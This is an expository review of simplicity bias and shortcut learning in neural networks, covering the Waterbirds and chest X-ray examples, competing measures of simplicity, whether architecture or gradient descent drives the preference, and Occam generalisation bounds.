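# Simple shortcuts and complex solutions: how a preference for simplicity leads learners to spurious correlations

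## Background: how a model can fit its data and learn the wrong rule

Simplicity bias is the tendency of a machine-learning system to fit its data with simple functions when more complex ones would fit as well or better. This tendency helps the system predict new cases that resemble the old ones. But if an easily detected property happens to correlate with the right answer in the training data, the system may learn to rely on that property and then fail on cases where the correlation doesn't hold. Researchers call such a correlation spurious, and a rule that relies on it a shortcut.

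Most of the research concerns supervised learning. A developer collects examples, each pairing an input (such as a photograph) with a label (the name of the animal in it). A training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, until the model's predictions match the labels. The trained model is a rule that assigns a label to any input, including inputs nobody collected. The developer usually has an intended rule in mind but can rarely write it down, which is why she needs examples. But Bell and Wang (2024) point out in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* that infinitely many rules fit any fixed training set perfectly, and that developers have only limited control over which one the training algorithm finds.

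### The Waterbirds images

A small artificial dataset called Waterbirds makes the problem easy to see. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to label each bird as a waterbird, such as a gull, puffin or pelican, or as a landbird, meaning any other bird. In the training set, they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. Researchers still use the images, and *SwordBench* (2026) includes them in a benchmark of image models.

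A feature is any property of the input that a model can use to predict the label. The bird's own appearance is the core feature because the designers want the model to learn how appearance relates to the label, and that relation holds wherever people will use the model. The background is a spurious feature because it correlates with the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere.

Bird and background together divide the images into four groups. The training counts below come from *ExMap* (2024) and the test counts from *SwordBench*.

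| Bird | Background | Training images | Test images | Answer from the background alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird | Land | 3,498 | 2,255 | Right |
| Landbird | Water | 184 | 2,255 | Wrong |
| Waterbird | Land | 56 | 642 | Wrong |
| Waterbird | Water | 1,057 | 642 | Right |

The 184 landbirds on water and the 56 waterbirds on land are the minority groups, the training examples in which the spurious feature points to the wrong label.

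Suppose a model ignores the bird and predicts "waterbird" whenever it detects water. This rule gets 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images right, or 95.0%. It would do about as well on in-distribution images, meaning new images drawn in the same way as the training images. The test images are out-of-distribution because Sagawa and colleagues spread each kind of bird evenly over both backgrounds, so the rule gets only half of them right (2,897 of 5,794). If someone swapped the backgrounds of the training images, so that 95% of waterbirds stood on land, the rule would be right only on the 240 images it had previously misclassified, about 5%.

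Average accuracy is a poor way to detect this. A rule that labeled every bird a landbird would score 78% on the balanced test set, well above the background rule, only because most of the birds are landbirds. Researchers therefore also report worst-group accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on the combination of label and spurious feature where it does worst. The background rule's worst-group accuracy is 0% on both the training and test sets.

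Real networks fall between the background rule and the intended one. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, in the ordinary way, it classified every training image correctly. Its average test accuracy was 97.3%, with each group weighted by its share of the training set, and its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. The background rule would score 95% and 0%, so the network had learned a good deal about birds. Reliance on the background is the natural explanation for its errors in the worst group, but it may not be the only one, because waterbirds make up less than a quarter of the training images and a network can also err towards the more common label.

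### Perfect and imperfect shortcuts

People discussing shortcuts often confuse two situations that need different explanations. Waterbirds illustrates both, because researchers mainly use it in two versions (*AIM*, 2025).

In the "100%" version, every training waterbird is on water and every training landbird is on land. The background rule is a perfect shortcut because it gives the same answer as the intended rule on every training image. The data therefore provide no evidence for one rule over the other, and more images of the same kind would not help. Which rule the learner adopts depends entirely on its inductive bias, meaning everything about the learner, apart from the data, that makes it choose one rule that fits the data over another.

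The "95%" version, the one in the table, contains an imperfect shortcut. The background rule is less accurate than the intended rule even in training, where 240 images contradict it, but it is simpler, at least in the everyday sense that telling sea from forest is easier than telling a puffin from a crow. A learner that chose rules only by their training errors would reject the background rule, so if the learner relies on the background anyway, something must have outweighed those images.

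The distinction between perfect and imperfect shortcuts is less firm for large models. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied models with more than enough parameters to fit every training example. Such a model can use the spurious feature for the majority of images and memorise the exceptions. Relying on the background and memorising 240 exceptions scores 100% in training, just as the intended rule would if it fitted every label. Training accuracy then can't distinguish the two solutions, so which one the model learns depends on its inductive bias, as it does with a perfect shortcut. The researchers explain the poor results on minority groups by proposing that these models tend towards solutions that require less memorising. When the majority is large and the spurious feature is more informative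 than a noisy core feature, relying on the spurious feature leaves fewer examples to memorise.

### What "spurious" means

The word "spurious" misleadingly suggests an illusion. The survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) explains that in statistics, a spurious correlation is one that reflects coincidence or an outside variable rather than causation. Few machine-learning researchers apply that test. Bell and Wang classified 287 papers by their reasons for treating a correlation as spurious and found a causal criterion in only 12. Far more often, the reason was that the correlation fails to generalise (126 papers) or is irrelevant to the task (104). Other reasons were that it does social harm (80) or that a human would not use it (53). A paper could be counted under more than one reason.

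All of these complaints are compatible with the correlation being present in the data. In Waterbirds, the background agrees with the label in 4,555 training images. The survey's formal definition handles this case poorly, because it describes a spurious attribute as "non-predictive" of the label. Applied to the training set, that would exclude the Waterbirds background.

A correlation can be useful without being causal. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and the brightness of the night. Neither causes the other, since the phase of the moon drives both, but the link is stable, and a model that predicted tides from brightness might do fairly well. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) shows mathematically that, in the regression setting it analyses, there is a trade-off between reliance on the spurious feature and test error, which implies that using the feature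 can improve in-distribution predictions. If an image model will only be used on images like those it was trained on, preventing it from using the background may make it less accurate.

"Spurious" therefore means unreliable for a particular purpose, which someone has to state. Bell and Wang argue that every correlation fails in some distribution, so if a correlation had to hold under every possible change in the data, all correlations would be spurious. Whether the background of a bird photograph counts as spurious depends on where people will take the photographs.

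### Shortcuts among the rules that fit

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), the best-known general account of the problem, arranges decision rules in nested sets. The largest set contains every possible rule, most of them useless. A smaller set within it contains the rules that fit the training data. Some of these overfit, meaning that they depend on peculiarities of the particular training examples and do badly even on new data from the same distribution. The rest also succeed on an in-distribution test. They consist of the intended rule, which also works out-of-distribution, and shortcuts, which do not.

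One practical consequence is that the usual check in machine learning, holding back a random part of the data for testing, cannot expose a shortcut. The held-back part contains the same correlation. (The scheme suits perfect shortcuts best. An imperfect one belongs in it only if "fit" allows for some errors.)

Their demonstration uses simple images of stars and moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: classify by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. A small network with three fully connected layers learned the location rule. It did very well on new images that followed the same pattern, but no better than random guessing on images that broke it.

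The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a popular account of the same work, concludes that there is no reason to expect the network to prefer shape or location, since both are valid solutions in training. That seems right about the data but too strong about the network, because its architecture also helps determine which solution it learns. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in an image, could not have taken the location shortcut. They list the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) and the optimisation method as further parts of the inductive bias.

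Natural photographs can contain the same kind of shortcut without anyone having put it there deliberately. Cows mostly stand on grass, so a network can get most cow photographs right by detecting grass. Geirhos and colleagues report that networks trained on such photographs fail to recognise a cow on a beach. A network may also label a green hillside with no animals on it a "herd of grazing sheep". Grass is an imperfect shortcut for recognising cows, since some training photographs presumably show cows elsewhere. Geirhos and colleagues think that collecting more photographs does not remove the shortcut, because the correlation comes from how cows live, not from a small sample.

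Their medical case comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018), which trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% of images were labeled as pneumonia, and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% were. The study measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on both hospitals reached 0.931 on new X-rays from those hospitals, but only 0.815 on X-rays from a third source in Indiana. Within a single hospital, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, the same network reached 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

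Zech and colleagues trained a network, separate from their pneumonia model, to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was correct for 99.95% of NIH images. Geirhos and colleagues mistakenly attribute this near-perfect accuracy to the pneumonia model. The result shows that the X-rays contain clues to their origin, including metal markers in the corner of the image, but not that the pneumonia model used them.

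A further experiment in the same study comes much closer to showing that the network used the hospital to predict pneumonia. Zech and colleagues assembled sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. When trained with a pneumonia rate of 5% at both hospitals, the network scored 0.739 on new cases from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on new cases from the same hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are rough because that set contained only 39 pneumonia cases, but the improvement at the original hospitals is large and hard to explain unless the network was using the hospital.

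The X-ray example does not fit neatly into either of the two situations above. Detecting pneumonia from the lungs was hard, and this network did it only moderately well. Knowing which hospital an X-ray came from gave the network real additional information about who had pneumonia, so using it was correct by the only standard that training applied.

To predict the label of a new photograph, a learner has to favour some of the rules that fit its training data over others, so removing its preference for simple rules is not enough to solve the problem. A lookup table that stores all 4,795 Waterbirds training images with their labels fits them perfectly, and so does any rule that agrees with the table on those images and answers arbitrarily on all others. The training data cannot exclude such rules, which illustrates Geirhos and colleagues' general point that data cannot replace making assumptions.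 A preference for simple rules leads the learner to reject the lookup table and similar rules, but it can also lead the learner to favour the rule that a water background means a waterbird.

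## What "simple" means, and where the preference for it comes from

Most people would call the rule "a water background means a waterbird" simple and a table of 4,795 stored images complicated without needing a definition, but closer comparisons require one. Researchers use at least seven measures of simplicity, and some rank the same two rules in opposite orders. They also disagree about where the preference for simple rules comes from. Some attribute it to a network's architecture, meaning the arrangement of its units and the functions they compute. Others attribute it to gradient descent, the training procedure that repeatedly adjusts the parameters in the direction that most reduces the training error.

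### The shortest program

The most general measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object in some fixed programming language. It can be applied to a rule by listing the rule's outputs for every possible input. A yes-or-no rule about strings of 7 bits has 128 possible inputs, so its outputs form a string of 128 bits. With the inputs in counting order, the rule "repeat the last bit" gives 010101…, which a program can produce by printing "01" 64 times. A rule whose outputs came from 128 coin tosses almost always needs a program about as long as the list. There are 2^128 possible lists but fewer than 2^118 programs shorter than 118 bits, so fewer than one list in a thousand can be produced by a program more than ten bits shorter than the list.

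No algorithm can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every string. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) use a substitute based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which scans a string and adds each new pattern to a dictionary. Repetitive strings need only a small dictionary.

The result also depends on the programming language. Suppose the shortest program for some rule takes 500 bits in language A, and an interpreter for A takes 2,000 bits in language B. Running the program through the interpreter shows that the rule's complexity in B is at most 2,500 bits. The same argument works in the other direction with an interpreter for B written in A, so an object's complexity in the two languages never differs by more than a constant, however long or complicated the object is. For very long strings the constant hardly matters, which is why theorists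 often ignore it.

The constant matters a great deal when someone compares two particular rules. Let a and b be the lengths of the two interpreters in bits. If one rule is d bits shorter than another in language A, it is certain to be shorter in language B only if d is greater than a + b. Otherwise, the order may change. For example, the background rule for Waterbirds is very short in a language with a ready-made command for detecting water, but the intended rule might be shorter in a language with commands for beaks and webbed feet. An interpreter between these languages has to define the missing commands, so the constant is about as large as the difference in length between the two rules.

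Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) note in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* that a rule's description length also depends on the learning algorithm, because the algorithm can contain any amount of prior knowledge about the task.

### Shape and sensitivity

Several other measures concern the shape of the function that a rule computes, whatever the length of its program.

One measure of simplicity is the number of linear pieces in the decision boundary, the surface between inputs that a rule labels differently. With a single numerical feature, a rule that labels everything above zero "yes" needs one cut. If the "yes" cases lie near −1 and +1 and the "no" cases near 0, separating them takes two cuts. This measure suits the artificial "slab" datasets of *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), where some features need more cuts than others.

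Another is frequency content. Fourier analysis rewrites a function as a sum of waves, and a function that changes abruptly or often needs large waves of high frequency. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, define complexity as the average frequency, weighted by the size of each wave:

C = Σ k·a(k) / Σ a(k)

Here a(k) is the size of the wave with frequency k. A single wave of frequency 1 scores 1, and adding an equally large wave of frequency 9 raises the score to 5. Another version of the score uses polynomials of increasing order in place of waves.

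Sensitivity is how readily the answer changes when the input changes slightly. For a rule on bit strings, one can measure it by counting the single-bit changes that would alter the answer for each input, then averaging the counts over all inputs. "Repeat the last bit" has a sensitivity of 1, since only the last bit matters. "Are all seven bits 1?" has a sensitivity of about 0.11, because for most inputs no single change affects the answer. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives the everyday example of a spreadsheet in which a different day of the week can abruptly change the right answer. Similar photographs mostly have the same label.

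The same paper measures trained networks by total variation, because Fourier measurements proved delicate to implement. One picks two training inputs, moves from one to the other in a straight line through intermediate points x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, and adds up every rise and fall in the output:

|f(x₂) − f(x₁)| + |f(x₃) − f(x₂)| + …

The measure is the average total variation over many pairs. An output that climbs steadily from 0 to 1 has a total variation of 1. If it climbs to 1, drops back to 0 and climbs to 1 again, the total is 3. Teney and colleagues found that this measure correlates closely with a Fourier-based one. Average total variation depends on the scale of the output, so doubling all of a network's scores doubles its measured complexity, even though its decisions stay the same.

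In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) instead base their definition on how much of the input a model uses. An input is a list of d numbers, and a projection keeps only the part that lies along k chosen directions, where k is much smaller than d. The model's output must hardly change when that part of one input is combined with the rest of another. They also require that a second model trained only on the discarded part reach high accuracy. Without this condition, the definition would include models that ignore only useless information. For example, a model that receives 1,000 measurements and uses only the first would qualify if the other 999 were also enough to predict the label.

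### Speed of learning

The last measure treats a rule as simple if a given learner picks it up from few examples. Marty and colleagues calculate it by prequential coding, in which a sender transmits the labels of a dataset one at a time to a receiver who already has the inputs. Before each label, both parties train the same model on the labels sent so far. If the model gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label costs −log₂ p bits, so a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing and an even guess between two labels costs one bit. After the last label, the receiver can train the final model without any further information. The bits beyond what the final model itself would have needed are therefore the cost of describing that model:

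L ≈ Σ [log₂ pₙ(yᵢ | xᵢ) − log₂ pᵢ(yᵢ | xᵢ)], summed over i = 1, …, n

In this formula, pᵢ is the model's prediction after training on the first i − 1 examples, and pₙ is the final model's prediction. Suppose a learner guesses evenly between two labels for the first 20 examples and is confidently right from then on. The description length of the rule it learned is 20 bits. If the learner needed 2,000 examples to learn another rule, that rule's description length would be 2,000 bits.

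Retraining a network after every label would take far too long, so Marty and colleagues retrain it at increasingly wide intervals. The estimate also requires enough data for the final model to converge.

### When the measures disagree

The measures often agree. In the random networks that Teney and colleagues examined for *Neural Redshift*, frequency, polynomial order and compressibility were closely correlated. But this correlation depends on the functions those networks compute, and it does not hold for all functions.

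The standard example is parity, which is 1 if a bit string contains an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. A program for it is very short in any ordinary language, since it only has to add up the bits and check whether the sum is odd. But changing any bit of any input changes the answer, so on 7-bit strings parity has a sensitivity of 7, the highest possible. A rule whose answers are set by coin toss has a sensitivity of about 3.5, because flipping a bit has an even chance of changing the answer. Parity is therefore much simpler than a typical random rule by program length, but much more complex by sensitivity.

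Similarly, a rule can be simple when measured by dimension but complex when measured by frequency. For example, a rule that uses only the first of 1,000 measurements, but changes its answer a hundred times as that measurement rises, depends on a single direction and has a very high frequency.

The claim that networks prefer simple functions is incomplete unless it specifies a measure of simplicity. *Neural Redshift* notes that standard architectures have trouble with parity and similar tasks, and attributes this to the tasks' high-frequency patterns. A short program can compute parity, so parity should be easy if networks preferred short programs as such. Measures based on frequency and sensitivity correctly predict that it is hard.

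### Does "simple" just mean "whatever networks learn"?

Simplicity can't explain why networks learn a rule if researchers call the rule simple only because networks learn it. Researchers can avoid this circularity by calculating a rule's complexity before training any network on the task.

Linear pieces, frequency, sensitivity, total variation and the Lempel-Ziv measure all pass this test when someone can write down the candidate rules. Kolmogorov complexity passes in principle, but nobody can calculate it in general, and choosing the description language after seeing the results would make the definition circular again. Morwani and colleagues' definition is mostly a diagnostic tool, because it describes what a trained model depends on.

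Prequential code length is the doubtful case, since calculating it means training the learner. It can still be used to make testable predictions. Marty and colleagues measure each feature's code length on a separate dataset, after shuffling all the other features so that they carry no information. They then use those code lengths to predict which feature a network will rely on when several are present together. This prediction could be wrong, because the network could rely on a different feature. But the measure explains less than the others do, because it assumes that some features are easier for this learner without explaining why.

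It is practical to accept this circularity because the measures that most clearly avoid it are also the hardest to apply to photographs. Nobody knows how to write "looks like a puffin" as a short formula over pixels, and training a network on shuffled data is easier.

Researchers who study random networks avoid the problem in another way, by measuring the functions a network computes before it has seen any data. Any simplicity they find therefore cannot come from training.

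### The case for architecture

Setting a network's weights at random many times, and recording the function that results each time, shows how likely the architecture is to produce each function. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis argued in 2018 that this distribution is heavily biased toward simple functions. As Mingard and colleagues report the result, the probability of a function f is at most about 2^(−aK(f) + b), where K(f) is its approximate complexity and a and b are constants. De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd reached a similar conclusion about random deep networks. Because the formula gives only an upper limit, it means that complex functions must be rare, but not that every simple function is common. Parity may be a simple function that is rare.

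Mingard and colleagues tested whether this bias is what makes networks predict well. Earlier studies could not vary the bias much, so some other property of the networks might have been responsible. The new study used functions on 7-bit strings. There are 2^128 such functions, or about 3 × 10^38. The network had 10 layers of 40 units, each applying the tanh function, an S-shaped curve. In such a network, widening the spread of the random weights weakens the preference for simple functions. The researchers compared a spread of 1 with spreads of up to 8 and drew 100 million random settings of the weights. If every function were equally likely, these draws would almost certainly not repeat one.

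The researchers estimate that the network with a spread of 8 still produced the simplest functions about 10^25 times as often as the average function. Even so, most of the functions it produced were complex, because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. With a spread of 1, the probability of each function fell at about the same exponential rate as the number of functions grew as complexity increased, so the network was about equally likely to produce a function at any level of complexity.

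They then trained both networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. They repeated this from 1,000 random starting settings for each target rule. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit each training set. When the target was simple, the network with the stronger bias made far fewer errors on the test inputs. When the target was very complex, both networks did badly. A learner that picked at random, with equal probability, from all the functions that fit did no better than chance.

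Both networks used the same training algorithm, so the algorithm can't account for the difference between them. However, the spread of the initial weights is not part of the architecture, and it also determines where gradient descent starts. To address this, Teney and colleagues in *Neural Redshift* started gradient descent from a complex function in an architecture that favours simple ones, and the solutions it reached were not complex. They conclude that a bias in the architecture affects the network both before and after training.

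In the main experiments in *Neural Redshift*, Teney and colleagues gave small, untrained networks random weights and measured the complexity of their outputs over a regular grid of inputs. With ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, almost every network computed a simple function, regardless of its depth or the size of its weights. With tanh, Gaussian or sine units, complexity rose steeply with depth and weight size. Connections that skip layers lowered complexity, and units that multiply signals together raised it. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, stopped complexity from growing with the weights. The number of units per layer made no difference.

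The preference for simplicity is a property of certain popular components. Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference for any frequency. With random weights, it computed functions that looked like white noise. They could train it with gradient descent but found it practically useless.

One of their experiments links the architecture to shortcuts. They placed a band of coloured pixels next to images of handwritten digits, and both the colour and the digit predicted the label. In networks with tanh, Gaussian or sine units, they could raise the preferred complexity by multiplying each unit's input by a larger constant. When the constant was small, the networks relied on the colour. They learned the digit best at intermediate values and less well at higher ones. The optimiser and the data stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the architecture can determine which of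 two features a network learns. However, the networks had only two layers, and the colour was an artificial feature with a simple linear relation to the label.

The usual explanation for why random weights favour simple functions is redundancy. If a small network can compute a function, a large network can compute it in an enormous number of ways, for example by giving the spare units no influence on the output and setting their other weights to anything. A function that needs every unit leaves no such freedom. In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) prove a version of this idea for ReLU networks. They consider a learner that picks uniformly at random from all the weight settings that fit the data. No one could run this learner in practice, but any preference it has for simplicity comes from the architecture.

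Suppose a small network with width w and depth d closely reproduces the true labels, and the learner uses a larger network with width W and depth D. With high probability, the learner's error on new data is then at most on the order of wdWD/n, where n is the number of training examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. The large network has roughly W²D weights, so when the small network is much smaller, this bound is far better than a count of the weights would suggest. Earlier proofs, such as that of Buzaglo and colleagues, required weights from a discrete set of values. With continuous weights, the probability that a spare unit has exactly zero influence is zero, so Madhow and Wang had to show that a small neighbourhood of weights works nearly as well.

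The theorem also applies to perfect shortcuts. The small network only has to match the labels on inputs that can occur in the training distribution, so a small network that detects water qualifies in the "100%" version of Waterbirds.

### The case for gradient descent

The rival explanation starts from the order in which networks learn. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, cite a 2017 study by Arpit and colleagues as evidence that networks tend to learn simple patterns before they memorise noise. Rahaman and colleagues gave the name "spectral bias" to a related tendency in 2019, namely that networks learn the low-frequency parts of a function earlier in training. Kalimeris and colleagues made a similar claim in the title of their paper from the same year, *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*. (SGD, or stochastic gradient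 descent, calculates each step from a small random part of the data.)

When gradient descent trains a linear model to minimise squared error, each independent component of the error shrinks by its own constant factor at every step. Suppose the factor is 0.9 for one pattern in the data and 0.999 for another. After 50 steps, about 0.5% of the error on the first pattern remains, compared with about 95% on the second. If training stops there, the model has learned the first pattern but almost nothing of the second.

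*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) explains that, in the limit of infinite width, training a neural network amounts to kernel regression, which predicts from the similarity between inputs using a measure of similarity fixed at initialisation. The architecture helps determine that measure. So even when gradient descent learns simple patterns first, the architecture partly determines which patterns count as simple.

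Morwani and colleagues prove a stronger result. In their data, one feature separates the two classes with a single cut, and any number of other features do so only with more complicated boundaries. The features are independent of each other once the label is known. For an infinitely wide ReLU network with one hidden layer, and under some technical conditions, they show that if gradient descent converges, it converges to a network that uses only the first feature. The proof relies on Chizat and Bach's earlier theorem that training in this setting maximizes the margin. Roughly, among networks with weights of a fixed size, training finds the one whose least confident training prediction is as confident as possible. The preference comes from the training procedure, since many other settings of the weights would also classify the data correctly.

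Experiments can separate the two explanations by comparing gradient descent with choosing weights at random in the same architecture. Chiang and colleagues proposed the "volume hypothesis", which says that among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that predict well take up much more volume. Gradient descent would then find a good one without preferring it. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, tested networks trained on few examples. Wider networks predicted better, and this benefit came from gradient descent. Adding depth worsened predictions similarly whether the weights were trained or random, so Peleg and Hein attribute that harm to the architecture.

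Peleg and Hein drew random weights until a setting fitted all the training examples. This method becomes impractically slow as the data grow, and according to Pakman and colleagues, the experiments stopped at 32 examples. Pakman and colleagues reached 600 with the Wang-Landau algorithm, a technique from statistical physics. The algorithm takes a random walk through the possible weight settings and increasingly penalizes combinations of training and test accuracy that it has often visited, which makes it less likely to return to them. One can calculate how many weight settings produce each combination from the size of the penalty needed to even out the visits.

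Their networks classified images of handwritten digits (MNIST) or clothing (Fashion-MNIST) into ten categories. Every weight was either +1 or −1. The results below are for the smallest of the three networks, which had about 76,000 weights. "Random" is the most common test accuracy among weight settings that fit all the training images.

| Dataset | Training images | Random | Gradient descent | Gap in points |
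|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy. With 30 training images, a typical random fit does much better than that, which supports the architectural explanation, but gradient descent is roughly twice as accurate as the random fit. With 600 images, the architecture and the data account for most of the performance. The gap between gradient descent and random fits shrinks with more images in most comparisons, but in a deeper network on MNIST it grew from 8.3 points with 300 images to 12.6 with 600.

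Pakman and colleagues conclude that the training procedure matters most when data are scarce and that its advantage generally shrinks as data grow. This is true of the gap in percentage points, but the ratio of errors is less consistent. On MNIST, the random fits make 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio falls from 1.7 to 1.4. It is therefore unclear whether the advantage would disappear with much more data. The experiment also measures accuracy, not simplicity, so some of gradient descent's lead may come from preferences other than one for simplicity. The researchers also acknowledge that networks with only two possible values per weight are unlike those in ordinary use.

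### Whether the explanations are compatible

The two explanations are compatible, as most of the researchers involved accept. Pakman and colleagues call the two biases complementary. Mingard and colleagues say their results do not rule out useful preferences in gradient descent, and *Neural Redshift* says much the same.

Mingard and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which random sampling and stochastic gradient descent found particular functions with similar probabilities, "to first order", across many datasets and architectures. Pakman and colleagues found accuracy gaps of up to 30 points. Both results can hold because the probabilities of functions vary over dozens of orders of magnitude, and two procedures can agree closely on that scale and still differ substantially in accuracy.

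The best reading of the evidence is that the architecture makes simple functions common, and that gradient descent usually improves on a typical choice among the functions that fit the training data. A network with no preference for any frequency remained practically useless even after training by gradient descent, so gradient descent is not enough on its own. With an ordinary architecture, choosing at random among the functions that fit 600 examples gave 75% accuracy on ten kinds of digit, so a suitable architecture achieves a good deal without gradient descent.

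This suggests that changing the optimiser alone is unlikely to reduce reliance on shortcuts much. The results of *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* are consistent with that, since its networks relied on the simplest feature under several optimisers. However, they also did so with several activation functions (the functions that units apply to their inputs), which fits less well with the importance that *Neural Redshift* gives to this choice. The two studies may not conflict, because *Neural Redshift* changed which feature its networks favoured by adjusting the scale of the signals as well as the type of unit, and replacing one function with another at its usual scale may have little effect.

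### Transformers

Most of this evidence comes from small networks that classify short strings or small images. Large language models use transformers, which process sequences of tokens (words or parts of words) and combine information from different positions.

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney and colleagues gave GPT-2, a transformer language model from 2019, random weights and a single random token, then had it generate 100 more tokens by always choosing the most probable next one. They repeated this 1,000 times with new weights and measured each sequence's complexity by how well it compressed. The sequences were relatively simple, as Goldblum and colleagues had found earlier, although one might expect a random model to produce random text. Replacing the model's usual activation function with ReLU made the sequences simpler, while tanh and sine made them more complex. The same changes occur in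 smaller networks, so the preference for simplicity in transformers probably comes from the same components.

The test is weaker evidence about shortcuts than the experiments on classifiers. A model that always picks the most probable token can easily fall into a loop, and repetitive output is not the same as a simple rule for assigning labels. Teney and colleagues suggest that the preference for simplicity might explain why language models tend to repeat themselves.

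*Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies the question in trained models by replacing their standard activation functions with learned ones. The learned functions helped little on ordinary text. They often helped a great deal on tasks such as addition and modular arithmetic, and made training two to three times faster on some of them. The standard transformer's preferences therefore seem to suit language fairly well and arithmetic badly. The models were tiny by current standards, and the researchers acknowledge that the effect of the architecture may vanish with more data.

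## Why simple rules can be trusted on familiar data and not beyond it

A short proof shows that a learner that picks simple rules will usually do well on new cases that resemble its training data. The proof does not assume that the world is simple. But it gives no reason to expect the simplest rule to be the intended one, so the learner may still pick a shortcut that fails when the data change.

### The argument for simplicity

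The argument has three premises:

- Before looking at the data, someone fixes a code that gives every candidate rule a description in bits.
- The training examples are independent random draws from one distribution, and future examples will come from the same distribution.
- Some rule with a short description gives the right label for every training example.

The conclusion is that this rule will rarely be wrong on future examples. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, give a standard version. If a rule has a description of L bits and fits all n training examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

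error ≤ (L × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

Here the error is the probability that the rule mislabels a new example from the same distribution, and δ is the probability of drawing an unrepresentative training set. Such results are called Occam bounds, after Occam's razor, the maxim that simpler explanations are preferable.

The proof begins with a single rule that is wrong in a fraction p of cases. The probability that it gets all n independent examples right is (1 − p)^n, which is at most e^(−np). If p is 1% and n is 10,000, the probability is about 2 × 10^−44.

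One bad rule is therefore very unlikely to look perfect, but a learner chooses among many rules, and one of them might fit by luck. Yaser Abu-Mostafa gives an example in his lectures on machine learning. A stranger correctly predicts the result of a football game by letter five weeks in a row, then asks for $50 to continue. The record is worthless if the stranger wrote to 32 people and sent each a different sequence of predictions, because one of the 32 sequences had to be right.

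Short rules carry less of this danger because there are few of them. No rule's description can be the beginning of another's, because a reader must be able to tell where each one ends. If one rule has the description "0", no other description can start with 0, so that rule uses up half of the available codes. A two-bit description uses up a quarter, and an L-bit description uses up 2^(−L). These fractions cannot add up to more than 1 (the Kraft inequality), so at most 2^L rules have descriptions of L bits or fewer.

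The last step of the proof divides the total risk δ among the rules in proportion to the codes each uses up, so a rule of L bits gets a share of δ × 2^(−L). A rule's bound is the error rate at which e^(−np) equals its share. A rule with a higher error rate than this has a chance smaller than its share of fitting all the training data. The shares add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ, no rule in the code fits all the training data while having an error rate above its bound. Because this holds for all rules at once, the learner can choose its rule after seeing the data, and by any method.

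### A better bound for the shortcut

Suppose there are 10,000 training examples and δ is 0.01. The intended rule takes 100 bits, and a shortcut that also fits every example takes 20. The bound for the intended rule is (100 × 0.693 + 4.605) / 10,000, or about 0.74%. The table also includes a lookup table that uses one bit per example, which is less than a real one would need.

| Rule that fits all 10,000 examples | Description length | Upper bound on error |
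|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 20 bits | 0.18% |
| Intended rule | 100 bits | 0.74% |
| Lookup table | 10,000 bits | 69% |

The bound for the lookup table is useless, since tossing a coin between two labels would be wrong only half the time.

The bounds for the other two rules are both correct, and the shortcut's bound is four times better. Both bounds apply only to data drawn in the same way as the training data, and the shortcut works on such data.

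The shortcut's guarantee comes partly from the intended rule. Yang and colleagues consider a learner that follows the strictest form of the minimum description length principle, which is to choose the shortest rule that fits all the data. The intended rule is a candidate, so the rule it chooses can't be longer than 100 bits. The chosen rule's error is therefore at most 0.74%, whichever rule it is.

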